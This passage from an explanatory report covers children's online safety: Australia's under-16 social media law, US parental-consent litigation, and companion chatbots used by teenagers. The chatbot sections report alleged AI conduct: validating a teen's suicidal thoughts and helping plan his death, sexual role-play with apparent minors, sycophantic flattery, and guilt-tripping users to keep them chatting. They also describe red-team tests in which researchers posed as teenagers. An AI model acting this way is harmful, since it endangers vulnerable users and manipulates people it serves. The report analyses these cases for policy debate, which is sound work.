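More worryingly, among children who had used social media in the previous four weeks, the share whose parent did not know rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. eSafety found this increase only among parents of girls and parents of 10- to 12-year-olds. Perhaps children hide their use now that it seems forbidden, or parents assume that the law has worked and stop asking. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, but either would make it harder for a child to get help after a frightening message. Arguments at home about technology were about as common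 as before.

### Whether less use would improve health

The studies so far mainly test whether the law reduced children's social media use. They can't show whether less use would make children healthier, because the law has barely changed use. eSafety found little or no change in wellbeing after three months, as would be expected even if social media is harmful.

The Melbourne study found high depressive symptoms in about 6 more adolescents per 100 among heavy users than among light users. If heavy use caused that whole difference, and the 10-point fall in account ownership meant 10 in every 100 children switched from heavy to light use, the law would prevent high symptoms in 0.6 children per 100, or about five in a survey of 803. Ordinary sampling error would hide a benefit that small.

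An expert quoted by the UK's Science Media Centre, which collects scientists' comments for journalists, said it was too early to conclude that the policy had failed. The expert wanted to know whether restrictions improve mental health and sleep and reduce self-harm and exposure to harmful content. Barnes and colleagues think the law may most help children who have not yet started using social media, since it is probably easier to delay a first account than to take one away. If so, the full effect might not appear for a decade.

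*Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of New South Wales study designed to examine health directly. The researchers plan to follow children aged 10 to 15 and their parents. They recruited 422 parent-child pairs, of whom 375 began the first survey in the six weeks before the law took effect. Follow-up surveys are planned for about 6, 12 and 18 months after the first, ending in May 2027.

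In each round, children answer questionnaires about anxiety, depression, wellbeing, eating, sleep and exercise. They also do a memory task, repeating a series of digits backwards while looking at neutral or emotional pictures. Those with smartphones upload screenshots of their screen time, which are more reliable than their own estimates. They then answer three short surveys a day for five days about their mood and what they have just experienced online and offline. Parents report how they manage their child's use, so the researchers can test whether the law's effect depends on rules and conversation at home.

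The study should show whether a child whose social media use falls also becomes less anxious, but it may not show why. The researchers collected data only once before the law, so they can't see how each child's symptoms were already changing. Depression generally becomes more common during adolescence, which could hide a benefit. Children who lose their accounts may also differ from those who keep them, for example by being more honest about their age. 83% of the parents have a university education, so the results may not apply to poorer families.

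In the UNSW announcement *Delaying children’s first use of social media may protect mental health*, Gilbert (2026) presents the study's first findings as a sign that the age of first use may matter as much as restricting access. Those findings, described earlier, link an early start to more anxiety, but they come from the round before the law and so cannot show its effects.

### The comparison with drinking ages

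iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reports that the government responded by comparing the law to minimum drinking ages. Teenagers still get hold of alcohol, but the legal age tells families and shops what society expects. By this argument, the law can be useful before most children obey it.

Some evidence suggests that expectations have changed. In eSafety's survey, the share of children who thought most children their age used social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, a much larger fall than in actual use. The share of parents who thought accounts were common among their child's friends fell from 73.4% to 60.0%, and the share who felt pressure to conform fell from 22.6% to 17.3%. These changes should make waiting easier, as they do in a delay agreement.

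However, parents also knew less about what their own children were doing. Some of the change in expectations may come from a mistaken belief that the law has stopped children using the apps, and it might not last once a child tells them the whole class is still on Snapchat. The comparison with alcohol also fails on parental permission. Most Australian states let parents give their own child a drink at home under supervision, but parents can't authorise an Instagram account for a 15-year-old.

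Critics of the ban disagree about what is wrong with it. Ferguson (2026), in *The Kids Are All Right Online*, argues that it was ineffective, and also unnecessary because graphs of rising mental health symptoms in the 2010s do not show that social media was the cause. Odgers, who also doubts the evidence of harm, would rather change the product. She told Smithsonian Magazine, in *Australia’s Social Media Ban for Teens May Not Be the Best Solution*, that the task is to design spaces that are "safe, effective, engaging and supportive". The Australian Human Rights Commission warned that a ban could cut young people off from friends, information and support, according to AdNews' *No access to social media might be as harmful as excessive use*.

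The Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, is convinced that social media harms children. But in *Social Media Bans early lessons from Australia* (2026), it warned that a ban might replace one failed experiment with another. It also accused the major platforms of a "malign compliance strategy". Stricter enforcement would address the charity's complaint that many accounts remained active, but not Odgers' objection, because a 16-year-old would still join the same feed. It would also increase the risk of the isolation that worries the Human Rights Commission.

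The government has also started to regulate platform design. According to Smalley, Australia passed laws in November 2026 that let account holders opt out of the algorithms that choose what they see. Unlike the minimum age, such a rule can also help people over 16.

### Enforcement in the first year

By March 2026, companies had removed, deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, according to Social Media Today. eSafety's *Social media minimum age*, an update published that month, acknowledged these removals but found major gaps in compliance. eSafety announced that it was investigating Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube. It was concerned about the repeated age checks, and also that companies did too little to stop children from opening new accounts.

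Meta's removals have since accelerated. Meta (2026) reports that it had removed more than 750,000 accounts by the end of June, including over 500,000 before the law took effect. It removed roughly as many again in the next five months. Meta credits better AI detection, easier reporting and stronger barriers to opening a new account. The threat of a fine may also have contributed, though the timing alone can't prove it.

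The investigations were still open in December 2026. Anika Wells, the communications minister, said there were "still far too many kids on social media" and that companies must comply or face the consequences. A group called the Digital Freedom Project is challenging the Act in the High Court.

Meta has made most of its account removals under the law since the three-month surveys, so they may understate the law's current effect. eSafety planned another survey round for the end of 2026, as did Barnes and colleagues. These should show whether the later removals reduced use or mostly closed spare accounts.

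## American states that require a parent's consent

Several American states have passed parental consent laws, which give parents a say that Australia's law does not. Utah passed the first in 2023, followed by states including Arkansas, Ohio, Mississippi, Tennessee, Louisiana, Georgia and Nebraska. These laws cover teenagers, whom the 1998 privacy law stops protecting at 13. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta, Google and Snap, has challenged them as restrictions on free speech, so some parents still don't have the power the laws were meant to give them.

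### How consent works in Nebraska

Nebraska's legislature passed the Parental Rights in Social Media Act in May 2025 by 46 votes to 3, according to the Nebraska Attorney General (2026), and it was due to take effect on 1 July 2026. The Act applies to websites and apps where people can open an account and communicate through posts. It exempts email, shopping, cloud storage and career sites, as well as services such as Netflix that mainly show content their owners select.

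*NetChoice v. Michael Hilgers* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Nebraska, describes the Act's requirements for opening an account. The company must verify the age of everyone who tries to sign up, including adults. If the person is under 18, a parent must expressly agree. The company also checks the parent's age, and the parent signs an oath, affirmation or form. The company may not keep any identifying information after the checks.

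The parent can withdraw consent later. While the account is open, the company must let the parent read every post the child makes and every message the child sends or receives, including private messages from friends. The company must also let the parent control the privacy settings and limit the child's time on the service. Parents have the same powers over a 17-year-old's account as over a 13-year-old's. A company that breaks the rules faces a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, and families can sue.

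The choice of 18 has little to do with research on when social media is most harmful. The bill's sponsor relied on the Surgeon General's 2023 advisory, which warned about adolescents in general. In court, the attorney general defended the Act partly by arguing that children cannot make contracts without a parent's approval.

### Utah's first attempt and Florida's mixture

Utah's 2023 law required age checks for all social media users and a parent's consent for under-18s to have an account. It gave parents access to the account and barred teenagers from using it between 10:30 pm and 6:30 am unless a parent changed the hours. Its main requirements never took effect, because legislators replaced the law in 2024. The replacement let teenagers open accounts without permission but required a parent's consent to loosen certain privacy settings. A federal judge blocked the replacement, and an appeals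 court heard the state's appeal in November 2025.

Florida bars children under 14 from holding an account on the services its law covers, even if a parent agrees. Children aged 14 and 15 need a parent's consent, and from 16 they can decide alone. The law covers only services with features the state considers addictive, such as infinite scroll and videos that play automatically.

The parent of a 13-year-old would therefore make the decision in Nebraska but have no say in Florida. For a 16-year-old, the parent would decide in Nebraska and the teenager in Florida.

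### The video game case behind the dispute

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the freedom of children, as well as adults, to speak and to read and watch what others say. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that banned shops from selling or renting violent video games to minors. Parents, grandparents, aunts and uncles could still buy the games for them, and California argued that the law supported parents' authority.

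The Court doubted that a state may punish someone for giving lawful speech to a child because the child's parents might disapprove. Parents can forbid a game themselves, but California had acted on behalf of all parents, including those who did not mind. The Court described this as governmental authority "subject only to a parental veto". It also thought the exception for parents undermined the state's case, because letting a child have the games whenever one parent approved made little sense if they were as dangerous as California claimed.

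When a law treats speech differently according to its topic, judges usually apply strict scrutiny. The state must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. Few laws pass this test. If the law applies regardless of what people are saying, judges may use intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to satisfy. Much of the litigation over social media is about which test applies.

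### Opposite rulings in Ohio and Nebraska

In June 2026, two federal courts applied *Brown* to consent laws and reached opposite results nine days apart.

Ohio's law requires a parent's consent for under-16s. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld it by two votes to one in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026). Judge Clay, who wrote the lead opinion, applied strict scrutiny and thought the law passed. He reasoned that California had kept particular content from children, whereas Ohio was trying to reduce the effects of unsupervised use, regardless of content. He also considered Ohio's evidence of harm stronger than California's. In his view, Ohio wanted parents involved because their involvement would itself make social media safer.

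Judge Ritz, who dissented, replied that an Ohio parent has to agree only once. After that, the child can use the service for years without further oversight, and Ritz could not see how a single permission would prevent lost sleep, bullying or depression. Ritz also doubted that a company could tell who was giving permission. One approved method is a call to a free telephone number, where the person answering would have no obvious way to know whether the caller was the child's mother or an older cousin.

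The ruling is a weaker endorsement of consent laws than the vote makes it look. Clay was the only judge on the panel who thought Ohio's law passed strict scrutiny. Judge Batchelder, who provided the second vote for Ohio, did not decide that question because she thought NetChoice had not done enough to prove its case.

In Nebraska, Judge John Gerrard blocked the age checks and the parental consent requirement four days before they were due to start. He applied strict scrutiny because the exemption for career sites made the law depend on a service's content. A service could avoid the law by switching to job advice, without changing its feed or adding parental controls.

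Gerrard accepted the state's evidence that social media had caused a mental health crisis among adolescents, though the studies of age and wellbeing don't support so firm a conclusion. But the evidence mainly concerned personalised feeds, and the Act also covered sites without them, such as the blogging service Dreamwidth. The state's expert report contained no scientific evidence on whether parental monitoring helps. Gerrard also rejected the argument that the state was merely supporting parents, quoting an earlier appeals court ruling that a government can't silence protected speech by "wrapping itself in the cloak of parental authority".

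He left the monitoring requirement in force because parents can choose whether to use the tools. A 15-year-old in Nebraska can now open an account without permission, but the company must still offer the parents a way to read the child's messages. Without a consent process, the company may not know who the parents are. The two sides argued relatively little about these tools, although they may be the most intrusive part of the Act for a teenager.

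### What the pornography ruling changed

In June 2025, before these decisions, the Supreme Court made age checks easier to defend. *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify that their users are adults. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that minors have no right to see such material and that the law burdened adults only incidentally.

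After that ruling, it is harder to argue that requiring adults to prove their age is always unconstitutional. But most of what teenagers read on social media is lawful for them. Gerrard read the decision as allowing age checks that keep children away from unprotected speech, and noted that Nebraska's Act also restricted speech about politics, religion and art. *Paxton* therefore helps states defend age checks, but does not settle whether they may require a parent's permission for ordinary conversation.

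### Where the cases stand

The table gives the most recent major ruling on eight of the state laws.

| State | Rule | Latest major ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | No accounts under 14, consent at 14 and 15 | Appeals court lifted the block, October 2026 |
| Georgia | Consent under 16 | Appeals court rejected NetChoice's challenge, October 2026 |
| Louisiana | Consent under 16 | Judge blocked it for some NetChoice members, 2025 |
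| Mississippi | Consent under 18 | Supreme Court let the state enforce it for now, August 2025 |
| Nebraska | Consent under 18 | Judge blocked age checks and consent, June 2026 |
| Ohio | Consent under 16 | Appeals court upheld it, June 2026, but it remained on hold |
| Tennessee | Consent under 18 | Judge declined to block it, June 2025 |
| Virginia | One hour a day under 16 unless a parent changes the limit | Judge blocked it, February 2026 |

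Trial judges have mostly sided with NetChoice, but appeals courts have recently sided with the states. Several of the states' victories leave open whether the laws are constitutional. NetChoice usually brings a facial challenge, which asks a court to strike down a law for everyone. It must then show that the law's unconstitutional uses are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. In Georgia, it had not supplied a full list of its members that the law covered, according to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026). A better-prepared case, or one brought by a single company, might still succeed.

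The Supreme Court has not yet decided whether these laws are constitutional. It let Mississippi enforce its law, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed not to block it at that stage even though he wrote that it was probably unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Allows Social Media Age Check Law for Now* (2025). In July 2026 the Court declined to stop Texas from enforcing a law that requires age checks and a parent's consent before minors download apps, according to Mealey's *High Court Leaves In Place Stay Of Injunctions* (2026). The Texas law applies to games and chatbots that children download as apps, as well as to social media.

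Ohio's case could finally bring a Supreme Court decision. In August 2026 the appeals court kept the state's law on hold to give NetChoice time to petition the Supreme Court (*NetChoice, LLC v. David Anthony Yost*, 2026). NetChoice was still preparing its petition in late October, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026).

Florida won on broader grounds than Georgia. The Straits Times' *Florida can enforce state law barring young kids from social media* (2026) reports that three judges unanimously found that the law applies regardless of what people discuss. Whether the law covers a service depends on the service's features. Gerrard had also suggested that a law aimed at addictive features might be constitutional. Legislators who want a law to survive a court challenge may therefore do better to regulate features than to exempt favoured kinds of content. Leaving the choice to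 parents helps less in court, because under *Brown* a parental exception can count against a law.

### Whether consent laws respect parents

A consent law is most useful to a parent who wants to refuse. Phone companies, browsers and the services already offer parental controls, but a child can evade them with a false age, a friend's tablet or an app the parent has never heard of. Under a consent law, the service must ask the parent before it opens an account, and it can't open one if the parent doesn't respond.

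This protection depends on the age check, because a platform won't ask for a parent's consent if a 15-year-old passes as 18. A consent rule also doesn't remove the pressure from other families, which agreements among parents to delay access are meant to relieve.

Families that allow social media now have more to do. If a Nebraska mother let her two teenagers each join four services, the Act as written would require eight checks of a teenager's age, eight checks of hers and eight signed forms, unless the companies shared the results. Adults without children must prove their age as well. FIRE's *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost*, a case summary by an American free-speech group, makes the same objection to Ohio's law. Nebraska's ban on keeping people's data reduces the privacy risk, but they must still hand over the data and trust the company to delete it.

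Some services may decide that obtaining consent is not worth the cost, as many did after 1998. Bluesky, a small social network, blocked all users in Mississippi in August 2025 instead of building the required checks, so children there could not use it even if a parent was willing to consent.

Consent laws work worst for children whose parents are absent or hostile. A 16-year-old whose father has left and whose mother is seriously ill may have nobody available to complete the checks. A gay teenager's parents may refuse because they disapprove, or agree and then read every message to a support group. Nebraska exempts emancipated minors, who are legally independent of their parents, but few teenagers have that status. For the others, a parent's refusal could last until they turn 18. The civil liberties groups that opposed a higher consent age in 1998 were concerned about much the same children.

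Clay conceded that some children would be unable to get permission, but he argued that even a parent who refuses for an irrelevant reason has become involved, which he called "a positive end unto itself". This argument is reasonable when a distracted parent had not thought about the subject, but it does not address the case of a child whose parent is the source of the danger.

The states reply more generally that somebody has to decide, and that without these laws the companies will. In *Statement From AG Wilson on Ruling in Social Media Parental-Consent Case* (2026), Ohio's attorney general, Andy Wilson, welcomed the June ruling, saying that parents should have a say in what their children see online. The states also point out that companies profit from the contracts children accept when they join. This is a good argument for involving the parents of a 13-year-old, who is unlikely to understand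 what those contracts allow. It is weaker for a 17-year-old, who can form an opinion about the risks and may have good reasons to want privacy.

### Newer state laws and bills in Congress

Some newer laws require a parent's consent for particular features instead of the whole account. From January 2027, New York will require companies to get a parent's consent before showing anyone under 18 an addictive feed or sending them notifications between midnight and 6 am. A teenager whose parents never respond can still have an account and message friends. Minnesota will require consent for under-16s from July 2027, but will ban infinite scroll, autoplay and personalised feeds for them even if a parent agrees.

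In Congress, senators have moved away from parental consent. The Protecting Kids on Social Media Act, a bipartisan bill of 2023, would have barred children under 13 from social media and required a parent's consent from 13 to 17. Three of the same senators and a new co-sponsor reintroduced the Kids Off Social Media Act in January 2025, without the consent rule. It would make the companies' usual minimum age of 13 a legal limit that parents could not waive, and ban personalised recommendations for users under 17. It would not require new age checks. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill in February 2025, but the full Senate and the House of Representatives still had to vote on it.

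## Companion chatbots and the age of 18

American legislators mostly accept that teenagers will use social media under some conditions, but many campaigners and some legislators want no one under 18 to use companion chatbots. Common Sense Media proposed this limit in April 2025, after testing three companion apps with psychiatrists from Stanford University. The limit matches the age at which the law generally treats people as adults, and is not based on research comparing children of different ages. The proposal gained political support largely through lawsuits by parents whose children had died by suicide.

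### Two lawsuits by bereaved parents

Sewell Setzer III, a boy from Florida, started using Character.AI in 2023, around the time he turned 14. The app lets people talk to invented characters, and he grew attached to one modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. He died in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. She alleged that he had become withdrawn and given up basketball, and that the chatbot had held sexualised conversations with him and presented itself as a real person. *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors* (Koh, 2026) quotes her claim that the company gave him "anthropomorphic, hypersexualised and frighteningly realistic experiences". *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (JURIST, 2026) notes that he had been struggling with his mental health.

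Character.AI expressed sorrow at his death and announced new safety features. In court, it argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, much as it protects video games. The judge rejected that argument and let most of the claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). However, she ruled early in the case and allowed the company to raise the argument again later.

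Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, used ChatGPT, a general chatbot. He died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Tech Justice Law's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a statement from lawyers on the family's side, says he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork, then confided in it about anxiety and later suicide. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT validated these thoughts for months, drew him away from his family and helped him plan his death. It also alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, and that nobody intervened. An amended complaint, reported by Ostrovsky (2025), alleges that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards on such conversations in the months before he died.

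OpenAI denies that it is liable. *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* (Lawler, 2025) reports that the company blamed "misuse" and pointed out that its terms forbid teenagers to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent. The company also relied on Section 230, the American law that protects online services from liability for what others post. According to the filing, ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times. *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (OpenAI, 2025) argues that the family's lawyers quoted selectively from Adam's chats, and that the full record includes "difficult facts" about his mental health and circumstances.

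No jury has heard either side's evidence. Suicide also rarely has a single cause, so even complete transcripts might not show whether a boy would have lived without the chatbot. But the argument about consent is weak, because OpenAI did not check at the time whether a parent had agreed.

### The parents in Congress, and where the cases stand

On 16 September 2025, Garcia and Matthew Raine testified to a Senate subcommittee. Raine described a homework helper that became a confidant and finally a "suicide coach". Garcia argued that Character.AI had designed its product to blur the difference between a person and a machine. A mother from Texas, who testified anonymously, said her autistic son had begun to harm himself and become violent after using Character.AI. She said that when she sued, the company tried to send the case to private arbitration and limit its liability to $100, under terms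 her son had accepted at 15.

Six weeks after the hearing, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to bar under-18s from companion chatbots.

Garcia's case ended without a trial. In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google, which had hired them, agreed to settle with her and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. Fortune (2026) reports that the filings contain no admission of liability, and the parties did not disclose the terms. The settlement leaves one trial judge's early ruling as the main decision on whether a companion chatbot's output is protected speech.

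The Raines' case is still open. A California court has combined it with others against OpenAI, and Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 by December 2026. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that in July the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. One dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product, in which case the families can win by proving that a design defect caused the harm. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would generally require the families to prove that the company was careless.

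States have also sued OpenAI, with Florida filing in June 2026 and eight more on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main complaint is that OpenAI told parents and others that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. OpenAI responded by pointing to its protections for teenagers and conceding that "no system can be perfect" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

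The lawsuits don't clearly support a minimum age of 18. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the ages of the people who died in five of the first cases as 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. That minimum would have applied to only two of them.

### How a companion differs from a search engine or a friend

A companion chatbot simulates affection. It may tell a user that it missed her or loves her, although it isn't known to feel anything. Adults who download such an app usually understand this and may enjoy the chatbot anyway. A 13-year-old may understand it too and still respond as she would to a person, since people easily become attached to characters they know are fictional.

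Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreeable answers higher. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model that Adam Raine used, because the update had made it too flattering. Suppose a 14-year-old girl tells a chatbot that her best friend has betrayed her. A classmate might know that the girl started the quarrel, but the chatbot has only her account, and its training makes it more likely to take her side.

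Many chatbots remember earlier conversations, so a user doesn't have to explain a problem again, and the exchange comes to resemble a relationship. But OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and could weaken as a conversation went on, so users who confide at length are likely to be less protected.

A chatbot is also available at any hour. A teenager who can't sleep at two in the morning would hesitate to wake a friend, but can talk to a companion. Some apps also discourage users from leaving. In 2025, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps, and found that in more than a third the chatbot tried to keep the user from going, for example by making them feel guilty. In their experiments with adults, these tactics kept people in the conversation longer.

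General chatbots share most of these features. Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study*, written by technical advisers to the Raine family, cites the family's case as evidence that the problem extends beyond products sold as companions. The advisers are partisan, but Adam Raine's use of ChatGPT does fit their claim.

### Researchers who posed as teenagers

Several groups have tested chatbots by pretending to be children. Common Sense Media's testers used Character.AI, Nomi and Replika as teenagers might. They easily got the chatbots to engage in sexual role-play, and some chatbots discouraged them from listening to real friends who were worried about them. Common Sense Media rated the risk to minors "unacceptable". It published examples of harmful answers but did not report how often they occurred.

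In 2025, adult researchers from two American campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, spent 50 hours talking to 50 Character.AI characters through accounts registered to children. They recorded 669 harmful interactions, or about one every four and a half minutes. The largest category was sexual, and included characters that presented themselves as adults and asked the supposed child to keep the relationship secret.

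The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT in *Fake Friend* (2025). Its researchers registered as 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They then sent 60 such prompts repeatedly through OpenAI's interface for software developers, and judged 53% of the 1,200 answers harmful. This interface bypasses the ordinary app, so the percentage doesn't show how often a child with a teenager's account would have received harmful answers.

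The strongest evidence for treating companions as a separate category comes from Ryan Brewster and colleagues, in *JAMA Network Open* (2025). They presented 25 chatbots with emergencies in the words of a teenager, such as suicidal thoughts or a sexual assault. Companions answered appropriately about 22% of the time. General chatbots did so about 83% of the time, which still means they failed in about one emergency in six.

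All these tests measure how a product responds when a user raises a dangerous subject, but they can't show how often children raise one. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers on such subjects are harmful. An average teenage user who sends 1,000 messages in a year, four of them about self-harm or drugs, would receive about two harmful answers and might never notice the failure rate. A teenager in serious distress who sends 300 such messages would receive about 150 harmful answers.

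The testers also steered conversations towards harmful topics, and campaign groups decided what counted as harmful. But short tests may miss the worst problems. In a separate study, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, asked three general chatbots 30 questions about suicide, repeating each question 100 times on each chatbot. The researchers acknowledged that they had not tested the long exchanges in which young people treat a chatbot as a companion (Fortune, 2025). One of them, Ateev Mehrotra, was also unimpressed by answers that only told the user to call a hotline.

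Companies have changed their products since most of these tests, so the percentages describe 2025 better than 2026.

### Ordinary users

Companion use is common among teenagers, though estimates depend on the definition. For *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 and found that 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. These figures included general chatbots used as companions. Only 33% had used one for friendship, emotional support, role-play or other social purposes. Among users, about a third found conversations with a companion at least as satisfying as those with friends, and about a third had felt uncomfortable with something a companion had said or done, but 80% spent more time with real friends.

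A much larger Gallup survey had similar results. 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports that the survey covered more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 33% had used AI as a companion, 68% had asked it for advice, and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if the other 7% were all companion users, roughly four in five companion users would still have had such a friend, so most are evidently not replacing all human company with AI.

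Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier than the others. As with the daily users in Common Sense Media's survey, it's unclear whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first. If the loneliness came first, the chatbot could even be helping. Something else could also cause both. For example, moving to a new school could leave a 15-year-old with no friends and more time alone with her phone.

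Shunsen Huang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents, who were 13 on average, at two points in time to test whether distress or dependence on AI comes first. Those with more anxiety and depression in the first survey were more likely to depend on AI in the second, but early dependence on AI did not predict later anxiety or depression. These results fit the idea that distress more often comes first, though two surveys can't prove it, and the study covered AI of all kinds, not just companion chatbots.

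If so, that is only partly reassuring, because it would mean that companions attract the teenagers least able to cope with a bad answer. In an online experiment by Pilyoung Kim and colleagues (2025), 11- to 15-year-olds compared a chatbot that spoke like a friend with one that made clear it was a machine. Those who preferred the friendlier one reported more stress and anxiety, and poorer relationships with family and friends.

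The randomised studies used adults. Cathy Fang and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks, by voice or text, for personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. People who used it most were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. Participants chose how long to use it, though, so the study, like a survey, can't show that heavy use caused these differences. It also had no group that went without a chatbot.

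In another set of studies, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced adults' loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and that the relief recurred over a week of daily use. A week is too short to show whether users stop calling their friends.

Bethanie Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika. The students were lonelier than students generally are, and 30 of them (3%) volunteered that the app had stopped them from thinking about suicide. Their accounts deserve some weight, but the study had no comparison group and included only current users, so it missed anyone who had quit because Replika harmed them.

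No one seems to have randomly assigned under-18s to use or avoid a companion chatbot for months and measured the effect on their mental health. Researchers also haven't tested whether the effects differ at 13, 15 and 17. The evidence on age is much poorer than it is for social media, where some studies compare ages. The argument for 18 depends instead on the severity of rare harms, and on the view that a company should show a product is safe before offering it to children.

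### What the companies changed

Character.AI went furthest, announcing on 29 October 2025, the day after the senators introduced their bill, that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s. It first limited them to two hours a day, and removed the feature by 25 November. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters. The company also introduced age assurance based on users' behaviour, with a selfie or identity document in doubtful cases. It said that under-18s were less than a tenth of its users, so the decision probably affected its business less than it would have affected a service that depended on teenagers.

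OpenAI continued to let teenagers use ChatGPT but tried to change what they would encounter. In September 2025 it introduced parental controls. A parent can link their account to a teenager's, then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off its memory. OpenAI may also notify the parent if it detects signs of acute distress. The teenager has to agree to the link and can later undo it, but OpenAI will then notify the parent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that use of the controls has been encouraging but does not give the number of families that had turned them on.

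In January 2026 OpenAI began using similar software to predict which users are under 18. Adults wrongly classified as teenagers can prove their age with a selfie or identity document. On 19 August OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which filters sexually explicit material and material that promotes self-harm, eating disorders, violence and dangerous activities. It applies to users who say they are under 18 and those OpenAI predicts are under 18. Koh points out that registration is voluntary, so a 15-year-old can avoid the filters by not logging in.

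Other companies have chosen different rules. In January 2026, Meta stopped teenagers from using its AI characters, after Reuters revealed internal guidelines that allowed "sensual" chats with children. Meta said those passages were mistakes and removed them. Google forbids Gemini to claim human feelings when it talks to a registered user under 18, but people can use Gemini without an account. Anthropic closes accounts that it believes belong to minors. Koh worries that teenagers will move to the chatbot with the fewest restrictions.

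One of the newer lawsuits raises doubts about relying on parents, who have little reason to look for parental controls if they don't suspect a danger. Mathias Habib, from Lebanon, began using ChatGPT in 2023, at 13 or younger, for schoolwork and photo captions. He died in April 2026, at 15. His father's lawsuit alleges that Mathias told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts in late March and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone. OpenAI already offered parental controls by then. "We were not worried," his father said of the family's attitude to ChatGPT, according to Focal News.

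### California, New York and Congress

California passed the first detailed state law on companion chatbots, SB 243, in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Companies must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service. A company that knows a user is under 18 must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to AI and should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law does not set a minimum age or require companies to find out which users are under 18.

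Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on the same day he signed this one. The stricter bill would have kept minors from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or having sexual conversations. Newsom thought it might end up banning teenagers from conversational AI altogether.

New York went further on 28 October 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *New York bans AI chatbots from posing as companions to children* (2026), companies must verify users' ages and remove certain features for under-18s. With a minor, a chatbot may not pretend to be human or to have feelings, suggest a personal or professional relationship, present itself as an authority, or frame answers as its own opinions. Under-18s can still use chatbots that follow these rules.

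The GUARD Act, as Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it, would be stricter still, requiring companies to verify the age of every account holder and bar minors from AI companions. It would also make it a crime, with fines of up to $100,000, to knowingly offer minors chatbots that solicit sexual conduct or encourage suicide. The bill defines companions as chatbots designed to simulate friendship, emotional exchange or therapy, so its reach would depend on how courts interpret that definition.

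| Law or bill | What under-18s may use | Age checks |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Companions, with reminders and limits on sexual content | Not required |
| New York, 2026 | Chatbots without companion features | Required |
| GUARD Act, as introduced | Chatbots that are not companions | Required for every account |

In June 2026, PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors as Federal Action* (2026) described states as filling a gap left by Congress. The GUARD Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it. Competing bills would give parents a larger role. The CHATBOT Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, would let parents set time limits and privacy settings. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes a June bill that also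 emphasises parental empowerment. A third bill, from July, would require parental safeguards and forbid romantic conversations with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

### Whether a ban would remove useful tools

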